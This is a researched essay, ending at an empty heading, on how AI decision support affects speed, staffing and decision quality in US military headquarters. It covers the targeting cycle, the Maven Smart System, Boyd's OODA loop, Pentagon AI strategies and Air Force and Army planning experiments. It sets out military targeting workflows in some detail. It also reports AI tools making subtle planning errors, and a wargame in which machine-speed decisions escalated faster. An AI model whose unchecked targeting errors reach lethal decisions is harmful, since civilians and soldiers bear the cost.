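# Speed, Staffing and Decision Quality in Militaries That Use AI Decision Support

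## What AI decision support does in a military headquarters

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to gather, rank or summarise information, or to propose actions, while a person makes the decision. Military headquarters use these systems to track friendly and enemy units on a map, pick out possible targets in satellite images, draft plans and schedule supplies. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support systems to the 1970s, when they ran on intricate decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data, and vendors now offer large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write briefings and reports.

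Many commanders expect AI decision support to let them decide faster and with fewer people. Its effect on their decisions depends on which parts of a headquarters' work the software speeds up and which parts still have to wait for a person.

### The staff and its planning process

A commander cannot read every report, count the ammunition and study the roads, so a staff of officers and civilians gathers information, plans, checks and advises. American staffs divide this work into numbered sections. In a joint headquarters, which commands units from several services, J-2 handles intelligence, J-3 operations, J-4 logistics, J-5 long-range plans and J-9 matters concerning civilians. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. According to ARSOF History's *The General Staff System*, the letter is G at a division or above and S at a brigade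 or below.

Staffs also keep running estimates, which are continuous assessments of whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether the force can support the next one. A Small Wars Journal (2025) article criticizes staffs for often handing over raw data when the commander needs conclusions. It cites an Army manual's warning of "flawed plans or bad decisions" when staffs let the estimates lapse.

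The US Army plans operations using a seven-step routine called the military decision-making process. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, describes who does what. When a mission arrives, the chief of staff or executive officer decides how long the headquarters can spend on each step. In the second step, mission analysis, the staff works out what the order from above requires, what forces it has, what it knows and what it is only assuming. The commander does a separate analysis at the same time and can compare the staff's work with it. During this step, the staff also sets the criteria for judging its options, before it has drawn up any.

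The staff then develops courses of action, the alternative plans the commander will choose from. It war-games each one, compares them and presents the result. The commander picks a plan, and the staff writes the order.

Staffs were cutting this process short well before AI arrived. The handbook's foreword reports that units with little time often omit steps, and that most Army trainers think this often degrades the mission. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, writes that trainers in division exercises typically see the plans cell develop a course of action and pass it to targeting without war-gaming it first. The comparison of options can also be a formality. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, describes staffs that habitually produce the plan their commander has already directed, "with two throwaways" beside it.

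Staffing is one limit on how quickly a division can plan. Its plans cell has nine authorised posts, and its future operations cell, which refines the plan for the next fight, has five. Harrell estimates that a properly staffed plans cell can complete every planning step in about two days, and he considers it unrealistic to do them all daily. He also defends the handover between the cells as a check on the plan, because the second team sees gaps that the first has stopped noticing.

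### The targeting cycle

Decisions about what to attack follow their own sequence, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides into six phases, some of which can overlap.

| Phase | Work | Who checks or approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander sets aims, priorities and criteria for urgent targets | The commander decides who else may validate targets or approve the target list |
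| 2. Target development | Analysts study enemy systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and build a folder on each candidate target | Intelligence agencies vet doubtful candidates; a board validates candidates |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists match weapons to targets | Trained and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians and their property |
| 4. Decision and force assignment | Planners assign aircraft, other forces and munitions | The commander approves, changes or rejects the list |
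| 5. Planning and execution | Units plan in detail and attack | Operators confirm the target's identity; staff confirm that attacking it still serves the aim |
| 6. Combat assessment | Analysts judge what the attack achieved | Commander and staff decide whether to attack again |

Vetting checks whether a target is what the analysts think it is. It is optional because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies, so commanders request it when the risk of misidentification is high or the site may also have a civilian use. Validation checks whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The staff also maintains a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The estimate of civilian harm in the third phase informs the decision but doesn't determine it, because the doctrine forbids a purely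 numerical rule. If the expected harm exceeds set limits, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

All this describes deliberate targeting, in which the staff plans attacks in advance. Dynamic targeting, usually done within the current 24 hours, deals with targets that appear during operations and may soon be gone. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards to both kinds. The staff has less time to make the same checks on a dynamic target, however, and the Joint Chiefs concede that it may be attacked on the basis of less detail.

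### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main AI decision support system for intelligence and targeting is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir with algorithms and software from many other companies. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment headquarters, first tried it in August 2020. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), that test did not go especially well, but by 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 all US combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that run operations, held licences.

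*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studies the development of the Maven Smart System. The system takes in data from many sensors, including images from commercial and military satellites, and the positions of friendly forces. Computer vision algorithms search the images and highlight objects that may be of military interest. The user sees a map of friendly forces and targets, the highlighted images, and a workflow that carries each proposed target from one desk to the next. The display varies with the user's role and security clearance.

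An analyst looks at a highlighted object and judges what it is. If it seems worth attacking, the software sends the request up the chain of command. Once a person approves it, Maven sends the target data and fire order directly to the artillery's own control system, so nobody has to retype coordinates. Damage assessments go back into the same data store. Probasco writes that without the system, staff do this by hand, which is slower and leaves more room for error. In exercises, the corps used about 20 people to match the output of a celebrated 2003 targeting cell that had more than 2,000.

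Formally, people make every important judgement in the cycle: whether the object is what the algorithm suggests, whether attacking it is lawful and useful, and whether to do it now. They also have to notice when the software is going wrong. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had seen an algorithm's performance decline as the weather changed, and had worked with the developers to improve it. To notice the decline, they had to look at the images with some care. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes such care less likely.

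Wood and colleagues treat processing intelligence and nominating targets as separate uses of AI, each with its own hazards. Maven's workflow joins the two, so a wrong label on an image can pass through the same workflow as a request to fire, and the people involved have to catch the error.

### Three meanings of speed

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, and that AI could cut processes that take hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, because "speed" can mean processing information faster, reaching one decision sooner, or making more decisions in a day.

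The air tasking cycle, the US routine for planning a day's air attacks, shows how much computing time can differ from the time staff take to complete a step. The cycle takes 72 hours from guidance to take-off. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software could allocate aircraft and weapons to targets in minutes, much as delivery firms schedule their vans. They still expect this step to take a few hours, compared with 12 to 18 now, because people must review the schedule and send it back for changes. This is a forecast for a system nobody has built yet, but they are right that human review would take up most of the remaining time.

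The third meaning is about volume. C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, reported in 2024 that the corps could pass a target in under one minute. The same article gave a goal for a different measure, which was to help a commander handle 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people share the decisions equally, each person has 72 seconds per decision, or 36 if a second person has to check each one. Some decisions will be easy, since Probasco also counts dismissing a target as a decision. Faster processing would not give people more time per decision at that rate, which would take more people or fewer decisions.

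Suppose a team needs 50 minutes to assemble the evidence on a target and a reviewer needs 10 minutes to check it. If software cut the assembly time to 5 minutes, the headquarters could decide in 15 minutes, or it could still take an hour and give the reviewer 55 minutes. It could also process four targets an hour. Each would still get a 10-minute check, but the reviewer would be busy for 40 minutes of every hour instead of 10. At six targets an hour the reviewer would have no slack, and at seven the checks would have to get shorter or someone else would have to help.

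Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make the same point about ammunition supply. Planners could use the time the software saves to respond faster or to study the plan and its alternatives for longer, and the commander chooses between the two.

### Decision quality and outcome

A faster decision may be better or worse than a slower one. Decision quality means how well people decided given what they could have known at the time, including whether they used sound evidence, considered real alternatives and checked their assumptions. Battlefield outcomes are a poor guide to decision quality because they also depend on luck and the enemy.

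Some uncertainty about an enemy's next move remains however much data a headquarters collects, so a commander can weigh everything properly and still lose. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of uncertainty with a coin. Enough tosses will establish that heads comes up half the time, but they won't help anyone predict the next toss. Similarly, Army doctrine quoted by Harrell describes a good plan as one that helps people act effectively when something unforeseen happens, whether or not events follow the plan.

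Bad decisions can likewise end harmlessly. Air planners have kept their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and different commands end up with different versions. Suppose new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, and a planner works from yesterday's copy. If the building happens to be empty when the bomb lands, nobody dies and the record shows no harm, but the decision was as poor as it would have been with a family inside. A shared system that updates everyone's list at once would remove this fault. It would improve the evidence behind decisions as well as their pace, so speed is not the only reason to use AI decision support.

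### The problem as CSET stated it

In an April 2025 CSET report, Probasco and colleagues accept that decision support can speed up decisions and reduce the number of people that certain tasks require. They worry that the assumptions organisations then make about speed and staffing can lead to "hasty or under-resourced decision-making" and put commanders under pressure to "do more with less". CSET's summary attributes the danger to "a false perception of AI capabilities".

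Too little time and too few resources are separate problems. A team of three may have a week to examine a question but lack the lawyers, engineers and second source of intelligence it requires, while a full staff may have only ninety seconds. Software that shortens the paperwork does not by itself solve either problem.

Probasco and colleagues propose that the speed and quantity of decisions should fit the contextual risk and the quality of the process and tools behind them. Contextual risk means how likely an error is in a particular decision, how much harm it would do, and whether anyone could undo it. Their model is an old system, the US Navy's Close-in Weapon System, a gun that defends ships at short range. The gun can fire without a human order, but crews switch on that setting only under strict conditions and by a well-known protocol.

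The passage is a warning based on reasoning, and it cites no experiment or case of a headquarters going wrong in this way. In 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explained more of how this could happen. AI speeds up some steps of a decision much more than others, and leaders who have seen the fast steps may underestimate how many people and how much time judgement still takes. A headquarters that has cut staff and time for this reason is also less able to keep working when the system fails.

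## Where the pressure to decide faster comes from

Long before they had AI, armed forces wanted a higher decision tempo, meaning quicker decisions and more of them in a given time. American officers learn its value from doctrine. The Pentagon's leaders have since made speed central to their AI policy, and headquarters can easily measure the gains in targets per day or minutes saved. Reports that rivals are also speeding up add to the urgency. Some of this pressure is justified, particularly when the enemy's actions determine how much time there is to decide.

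### Boyd's loop

Much of the vocabulary comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who described fighting as a loop of four activities: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). He started by asking why F-86 jets did consistently well against MiG-15s in the Korean War. According to INFORMS (2010), the operations research society, differences in armament, speed, manoeuvrability and training could not explain it. Boyd attributed it to quick changes of manoeuvre. A pilot who changes manoeuvres faster than the opponent can follow leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

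In a slide in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd 2018), the posthumous edition of his briefings, Boyd advised forces to keep up "a faster tempo or rhythm" than the enemy, but thought it preferable to get inside the enemy's loop. By this he meant acting in ways the enemy cannot make sense of, so that the enemy overreacts to some things and underreacts to others. Speed and deception can each produce that confusion.

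Boyd considered orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes what people notice, what they decide and how they act, but most short accounts of the loop cover it only briefly. In *Organic Design for Command and Control* (1987), he defines it as the "images, views, or impressions of the world" that people form from their heritage, culture, experience and present circumstances. He later added analysis and synthesis to that list (Slightly East of New, *An Orientation for IOHAI*, 2020).

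*Speed versus Quickness*, from Slightly East of New, describes a thought experiment in which one army spends months misleading another about where it will attack. The deceived army normally has the faster decision loop. When the attack comes, that army rushes to the wrong place, and its speed makes the mistake worse.

One of Boyd's examples of good command is the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish in the June 1967 war. Gavish had radio links, written reports and air reconnaissance, but spent most of his time visiting subordinate units or listening in on their radio networks. By listening in, he once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at another headquarters. Boyd contrasts this with the American response to a run of failures that included the evacuation of Saigon. The Americans' answer was to buy more sensors, computers, displays and satellites, and Boyd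 objected that this treated hardware as the solution. He also warned that rapid action without harmony and initiative ends in chaos, and that a force with harmony but no rapidity would become predictable and fail to adapt.

Most of this was lost as the loop spread. Polk writes in *A Critique of the Boyd Theory* that most of the services took only the four steps into their doctrine, as a convenient description of command and control, and that only the U.S. Marine Corps accepted the fuller theory. But Marines also read mainly about speed. *Warfighting*, a basic Marine Corps doctrinal manual, describes manoeuvre in time as generating "a faster operating tempo than the enemy". A note in the manual, reproduced in *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, attributes to Boyd the view that whoever consistently completes the cycle faster "gains an advantage that increases with each cycle".

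*Shaping and Adapting* (Tremblay, 2015) traces how the simplification took hold. Tremblay, a Marine major who had taught at the Infantry Officer Course, argues that the Corps came to prize absolute speed and efficiency over relative speed and effectiveness. Boyd left slides but hardly any prose, and few instructors have had time to work through the slides. The manual also draws the four steps as a circle, which suggests that whoever completes it first wins. The distinction between absolute and relative speed did survive in places. For example, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics* (1997) has a chapter called "Being Faster" with separate parts on timing and relative speed.

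Other critics blame Boyd himself. From the Green Notebook's *The Weakness of OODA* (2021) argues that because he wrote so little, admirers can read almost anything into the loop and then dismiss objections by saying he was "misunderstood". The British officer Jim Storr doubts that the loop exists. A division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out, so its loop should take 36 hours, but divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster than that. Storr argues that armies observe, orient and act continuously and decide only occasionally. That fits the running estimates and overlapping planning cells of a real headquarters better than a circle does. It also means that a headquarters has no single cycle time for software to shorten.

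Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, applies similar doubts to AI. The loop came from a duel between two pilots with similar aircraft and a limited amount to observe. A military command contains many people working at different paces, and one person's mistaken observation can spread to the others. Daniels also argues that a force can go through its loop so quickly that it loses touch with what the enemy is doing, when it would have gained more by waiting for the right moment. Boyd would probably have agreed, since Grant Hammond, who edited his briefings, writes that Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down.

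### The Pentagon's two AI strategies

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) promises both speed and quality, repeatedly using the phrase "better decisions faster". It names five outcomes that make up "decision advantage": understanding the battlespace, planning, supply, business operations, and "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains" (a kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it). The strategy also pictures AI readiness as a pyramid, with good data at the base and responsible AI at the top. An appendix lists questions for anyone who manages data, including how often the values match ground truth and whether the error is tolerable for the purpose.

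The Department of Defense says "we cannot afford to wait" and proposes to manage risk through "continuous deployment", with small releases, user feedback and quick corrections. It also calls for rigorous testing before wide adoption. Continuous deployment works better for maintenance schedules or payroll, where next week's release can fix this week's fault, than for targeting, where users may discover a fault only after a building has been destroyed.

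On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed an AI strategy for what the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", he tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

He does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for getting a system to do what people intend, in which case he is accepting some risk that the software won't. Elsewhere in the memo, "aligned" means consistent with a policy, so he may only have meant that offices can go ahead before they all agree. On either reading, he ranks the two risks the same way for the whole department, without giving exceptions or evidence. But the memo covers everything from office software for three million people to "kill chain execution", and the risks vary widely across that range. Delivering a contract-drafting tool late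 costs money, while an AI system that misidentifies a target can get people killed.

Most of the memo is about buying and fielding AI quickly. Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written in statute, and he names test and evaluation among the areas to clear of "blockers". The public text does not tell commanders to spend less time approving a strike. But the Department of War orders "operational cycle-time metrics" for seven lead projects, and one of these, Agent Network, is to develop AI for battle management and decision support. Its managers must report monthly on how fast the work goes.

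### What a headquarters can count

The memo calls for metrics for each AI system's usage and "mission impact", and makes these the main basis for future funding. Exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this measures success by the rate of adoption and ignores reliability and performance. The objection is slightly overstated, since mission impact could include both. However, the memo does not define mission impact, so it is harder to measure than log-ins and elapsed time, which software can record automatically.

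Commanders also describe their operations in numbers. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, made his remark about cutting hours or days to seconds in a March 2026 video about the war with Iran. He did not name the tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). His example was sifting data, so the remark is not evidence of how long anyone spends deciding whether to strike. In the same video, he said his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. A week earlier, he had described the opening attack as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

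These figures measure effort and leave out decisions not to strike. Suppose two targeting teams each receive 40 candidate targets in a shift. The first team spends four minutes on each and forwards all 40. The second spends four minutes on each of 30 targets and 12 minutes on each of ten doubtful ones, for an average of six minutes. It finds that six of the doubtful targets rest on old images, and forwards the other 34. The first team would look better on a display of targets forwarded and minutes per target. The second team's six refusals may have been the best work anyone did that day, but there is no strike damage to photograph, and no one can be certain what the strikes would have hit.

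An officer who asks for another look at a target adds minutes to a figure that superiors are watching, while the benefit of the extra look doesn't appear in any figure. This puts subtle pressure on officers to decide faster, even though neither Cooper nor Hegseth has publicly set a quota of targets and a sensible commander can ignore a display.

The pressure to decide faster also affects what militaries buy. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would prevent such harm, and so do not get them (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

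Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, writes that the scarcest resource in a headquarters is now "the willingness to say no". Denzel, a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, has watched language models produce orderly plans that give every objective balanced attention. Such a plan looks ready to brief before anyone has chosen which objective to give up if there are not enough forces for all of them, and the commander may not notice that this decision is missing.

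### Rivals and allies

An officer who wants more time to decide has to consider what the other side will do during that time. The 2023 strategy cites China and other competitors that have openly declared that they intend to use AI for military advantage, and the 2026 memo calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future". *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) likewise says rivalry between the United States, China and Russia triggered a race in military AI.

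The best-documented gains come from countries at war, although the public learns of them mostly through outside analysts. Kreps (2025) writes in *AI on the Frontline* that Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems recommended targets at an unprecedented scale and sped up operations, but also raised concerns about bias and misidentification. Ukraine's Delta system combines drone, satellite and other sensor data for commanders, and its developers sent out improvements within days while units were fighting. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. This concerned her because a person supervising several systems may not spot a wrong recommendation in time (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

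Israel got more recommendations, and engineers could change Delta's software faster. Only Mysyshyn's example concerns how long a decision takes. None of these examples shows that decisions improved. Still, a general who hears that an opponent decides in minutes will not want to take much longer.

Suppose two armies each need an hour to decide. If one cuts this to ten minutes, the other has good reason to follow. Once both take ten minutes, neither is ahead. They lose nothing if the 50 minutes they saved were all paperwork, but they make more mistakes if some of that time went on checking. Neither can go back alone without falling behind. Daniels describes another danger, seen in a 2020 wargame by RAND, a research organisation, where decisions at machine speed led to quicker escalation. The machines also responded less well than people might to signals that the other side wanted to calm things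 down. One wargame is thin evidence about real crises, but it suggests that deciding faster can leave both sides worse off, even when each has good reason to do it.

Allies can add to the pressure. Kreps imagines two allied teams that receive the same intelligence. One fires on the system's recommendation, and the other waits for a human review. The strike comes late, aircraft waste fuel, and over time the allies may trust each other less. Kreps proposes common rules for when a recommendation needs review. Without them, the team that waits could plausibly be blamed for the delay.

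### The case for speed

In missile defence, the attacker determines how much time the defender has. If a missile flying at 300 metres per second comes into view 15 kilometres from a ship, the crew has 50 seconds, so a decision that takes 60 seconds comes too late. Faster software can give people more time to think. If detecting and identifying the missile takes 30 seconds, the crew has 20 left to decide. If software cuts the 30 seconds to 5, the crew has 45.

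Moving targets impose a looser time limit. If a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for 20 minutes after an analyst spots it, a process that takes half an hour will be too slow to stop it, however careful the staff are, and the people its missiles kill would be victims of the delay. Speed can also improve the evidence, because a location confirmed two minutes ago is more likely to be still correct than one confirmed hours ago. The 2023 strategy counts timeliness as part of data quality, along with accuracy and completeness.

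The early weeks of the Iran war give this argument some support. Ten days after the first strikes, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent, according to DefenseScoop. These figures are more informative than a count of targets because they measure how much Iran was still attacking. They do not show how much of the decline came from quick decisions, rather than from the very large number of aircraft and bombs or from any choice by Iran to hold missiles back.

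Delay also causes problems away from the front. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), notes that AI can help produce a contract in hours instead of weeks and can predict which aircraft parts are about to fail. It warns that a department with a shrinking workforce could be left with too few people to keep working the old way and without the AI it needs to change. Boyd's slides also cite Napoleon, who said that he might lose a battle but would never lose a minute, and the German general Günther Blumentritt, who recalled the principle that "each minute ahead of the enemy is an advantage".

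The most attractive argument is that software can free time for judgement. Denzel describes this at US Forces Japan, whose work combines military readiness, alliance management, policy and diplomacy. Planners asked language models, including one they reached through the Maven Smart System, to describe the command's purpose in a single coherent scheme. Every version was tidy but failed somewhere, usually by making one role subordinate to another. Because each attempt took so little effort, the planners could produce many and study where they failed. They then advised the commander to accept three separate roles that do not fit into one hierarchy. Denzel concludes that faster drafting should lead staffs to take more time over the choices that only a commander can make. This is one planner's account of his own team, with no comparison to a team without AI, but it shows a staff using the saved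 time as optimists hope.

These arguments do not all apply to the same decisions. A crew under missile attack must decide before the missile arrives. A bridge or a headquarters building will usually still be there tomorrow, so the need for speed in missile defence is no reason to hurry an attack on it. Blumentritt's principle is limited in a similar way, because saving a minute helps only if the enemy would have used that minute.

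### From faster to better off

Cooper said in March that AI lets leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Such decisions give an advantage in the war only if they concern things that matter to the enemy and the enemy cannot recover from them. Reacting quickly does not guarantee either. TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) quotes Frans Osinga's study of Boyd, which observes that a force may react very fast and still be constantly surprised. Such a force has not used what it sees to understand its opponent better.

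Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a broader objection in November 2026, nine months into the Iran war. He told O'Connor that the military uses its targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Those systems do not assess whether striking more targets more quickly leads to victory. In his view, "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were then surprised when the war did not prove them right. Newsweek's account supports his point that the war did not prove them right. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

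Cooper, by contrast, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee that his forces "achieved our military objectives" in less than 40 days, according to the Department of War's *Centcom Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran, Enhanced Military Partnerships*. He and Feldstein may both be right, because an air campaign can badly damage a country's forces without making its government accept defeat. Cooper's command was responsible only for the military side.

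Feldstein's argument does not show that a slower campaign would have gone better, or that AI caused leaders to confuse activity with success. American leaders did that without AI. Newsweek likens Cooper's report to what Curtis LeMay, an Air Force general, said in the Korean War and what Donald Rumsfeld, as defense secretary, said about Afghanistan. But Feldstein is right that faster targeting cannot make up for a poor choice of aims. A headquarters that finds targets faster may report excellent daily totals but run out of useful targets sooner.

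The same reasoning applies to a single strike. Lewis told O'Connor that, in his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up these errors if it copies the way militaries work now. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision, because a military that does not assess the effects cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

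## What exercises show about faster planning

A tool is easier to judge in an exercise than in a war because organisers can give people similar problems with and without it and compare the plans. The US Air Force has run such comparisons since 2025. In one experiment, the best software worked faster than human planners and proposed far fewer unworkable plans.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

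The Air Force calls the series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. An event usually lasts two weeks. Software teams, mostly from companies, build a tool for one step of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Professional air battle managers then use the tool in a simulated battle. A larger event in May 2026, called MASH, linked tools for three steps.

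| Event | Task | People alone | With software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible and allowed, from attack to rescue | Baseline run | Decisions in a seventh of the time; three times as many valid solutions | Software errors on par with human ones |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Accuracy on par with people's |
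| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plan a whole action, with supporting forces, fuel and timing | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | 48% of human options workable, 97% of the best tool's |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six taskings in the same time | No figures released by the end of June 2026 |

In DASH-1, American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Practice from the first run probably helped them a little in the second. But practice alone is unlikely to have cut decision time to a seventh, so most of the gain probably came from the new software.

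How much faster the software was in DASH-2 depends on what is counted. Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the times in the table, which make the software 120 times faster from start to finish and 400 times faster per option. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) uses the per-option figure. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a lower figure, "sixteen-fold", in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. All these figures describe how fast the software made recommendations and exclude the time a person needs to read the options and choose one.

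The reports on quality seem to conflict. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, writes that the software was about as accurate as people. Claude said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies.

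Both can be right, because the software produced far more plans. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. With 300 options, a 70 per cent validity rate leaves 90 faulty ones to find, and a 90 per cent rate leaves 30. A person who writes three options with a 30 per cent error rate leaves about one.

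The software ranks its options, so nobody has to read all 300. But a tool that doesn't account for cloud when it picks a weapon probably won't account for it in the ranking either, and could rank the faulty plan first. Claude described the errors as subtle, and Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors take more expertise to catch.

The DASH-3 experiment provides the best evidence that AI can make planning faster and better. American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Ohlund explained the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). People and software worked from the same 20 or so pages of guidance and weapons data, but under pressure the people forgot or misremembered some of it,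 while the best tools made no such errors.

Several things favoured the software. The organisers chose problems outside the crews' normal training, and one participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. The 97 per cent is the best tool's score, compared with typical human performance, and Henley gives no score for the average tool in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. The score therefore does not show that the software would now keep infrared weapons away from clouds.

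Even so, 97 against 48 is a very large gap, and crews in a real war would also face unfamiliar problems and little time. The best AI was clearly faster and better on this task. Ohlund still did not consider any of the companies' tools ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

At MASH, the team used the time it saved to produce more. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the team could now do five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. That is about ten minutes each. Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory reported a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans in the second week. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) does not explain how quality was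 measured. The battle managers served as expert evaluators of software they were helping to improve, and its developers sat behind them.

### An Army brigade writes its orders with AI

Three captains in the 101st Airborne Division wrote an account for West Point's Modern War Institute of how their brigade used AI tools during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The staff produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains say is much faster than most brigades manage there. This also gave the units below the brigade more time to plan. Under an Army rule, a headquarters uses at most a third of the available planning time and leaves the rest to its subordinates. With 72 hours available, for instance, a brigade that finishes in 23 leaves its battalions 49.

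The AI did mostly clerical work. One tool extracted the tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's order, and within an hour the brigade sent its battalions a warning order, an early notice of the mission. Later, the plans officer stood by a map and described a defensive operation for about 20 minutes while a tool transcribed the talk. Half an hour after that, the staff had a draft order in the Army's format.

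The executive officer also had a tool write hard questions about the plan and took them to a staff meeting. One was what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. According to the captains, the time saved went into understanding the problem, picturing the fight and weighing risk. Sochia described the reverse at MASH.

The staff did not ask AI for courses of action. The captains argue that doing so would have harmed the process, because at this stage a commander decides where to concentrate forces, what the reserve will do and how much risk to accept. The brigade never tested this claim.

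It is also compatible with DASH-3, where software did well at producing "courses of action", although the term meant something different there. The crews had a defined problem, and the software looked for aircraft, routes, fuel and timings that would solve it. A brigade's course of action, by contrast, determines which part of the fight is decisive.

The tools made mistakes that could have killed soldiers in combat. They got unit names wrong, inverted phase lines (lines on a map that help units coordinate their movement), invented names for control measures and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that a system called Donovan had a related weakness, a lack of computational and geospatial reasoning.

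The brigade's section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to trust the drafts. But the captains do not say how many errors there were, and they could not list any that everyone missed. They also do not report an outside assessment of the orders or a comparison with a brigade that worked without AI.

One of the captains is the brigade's innovation officer, and keen users may get more from these tools than others would. War on the Rocks suggests this happened in another planning team, where members who persisted with the tool got better results.

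*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test of mission analysis. It gave 20 language models the documents for ten invented crises and asked for a mission analysis of each. Another model graded the answers against 1,257 requirements written by experts. The grading model's scores agreed only moderately with those of four qualified planners, but the planners agreed with each other about as well.

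The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. Models met 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, but only 33 per cent when they had to infer it. They scored lowest, at 31 per cent, on working out what the commander still needed to know before deciding.

Six in ten failures were omissions, which are hard to catch by checking drafts. A section chief can see an invented name on the page but has to know the mission well to notice a missing task. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs by human staffs for comparison, so the scores do not show that people would do better. However, the scores do support the brigade's choice to have AI extract what an order states while officers judged the assumptions and risks.

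### Forecasts for ammunition and air tasking

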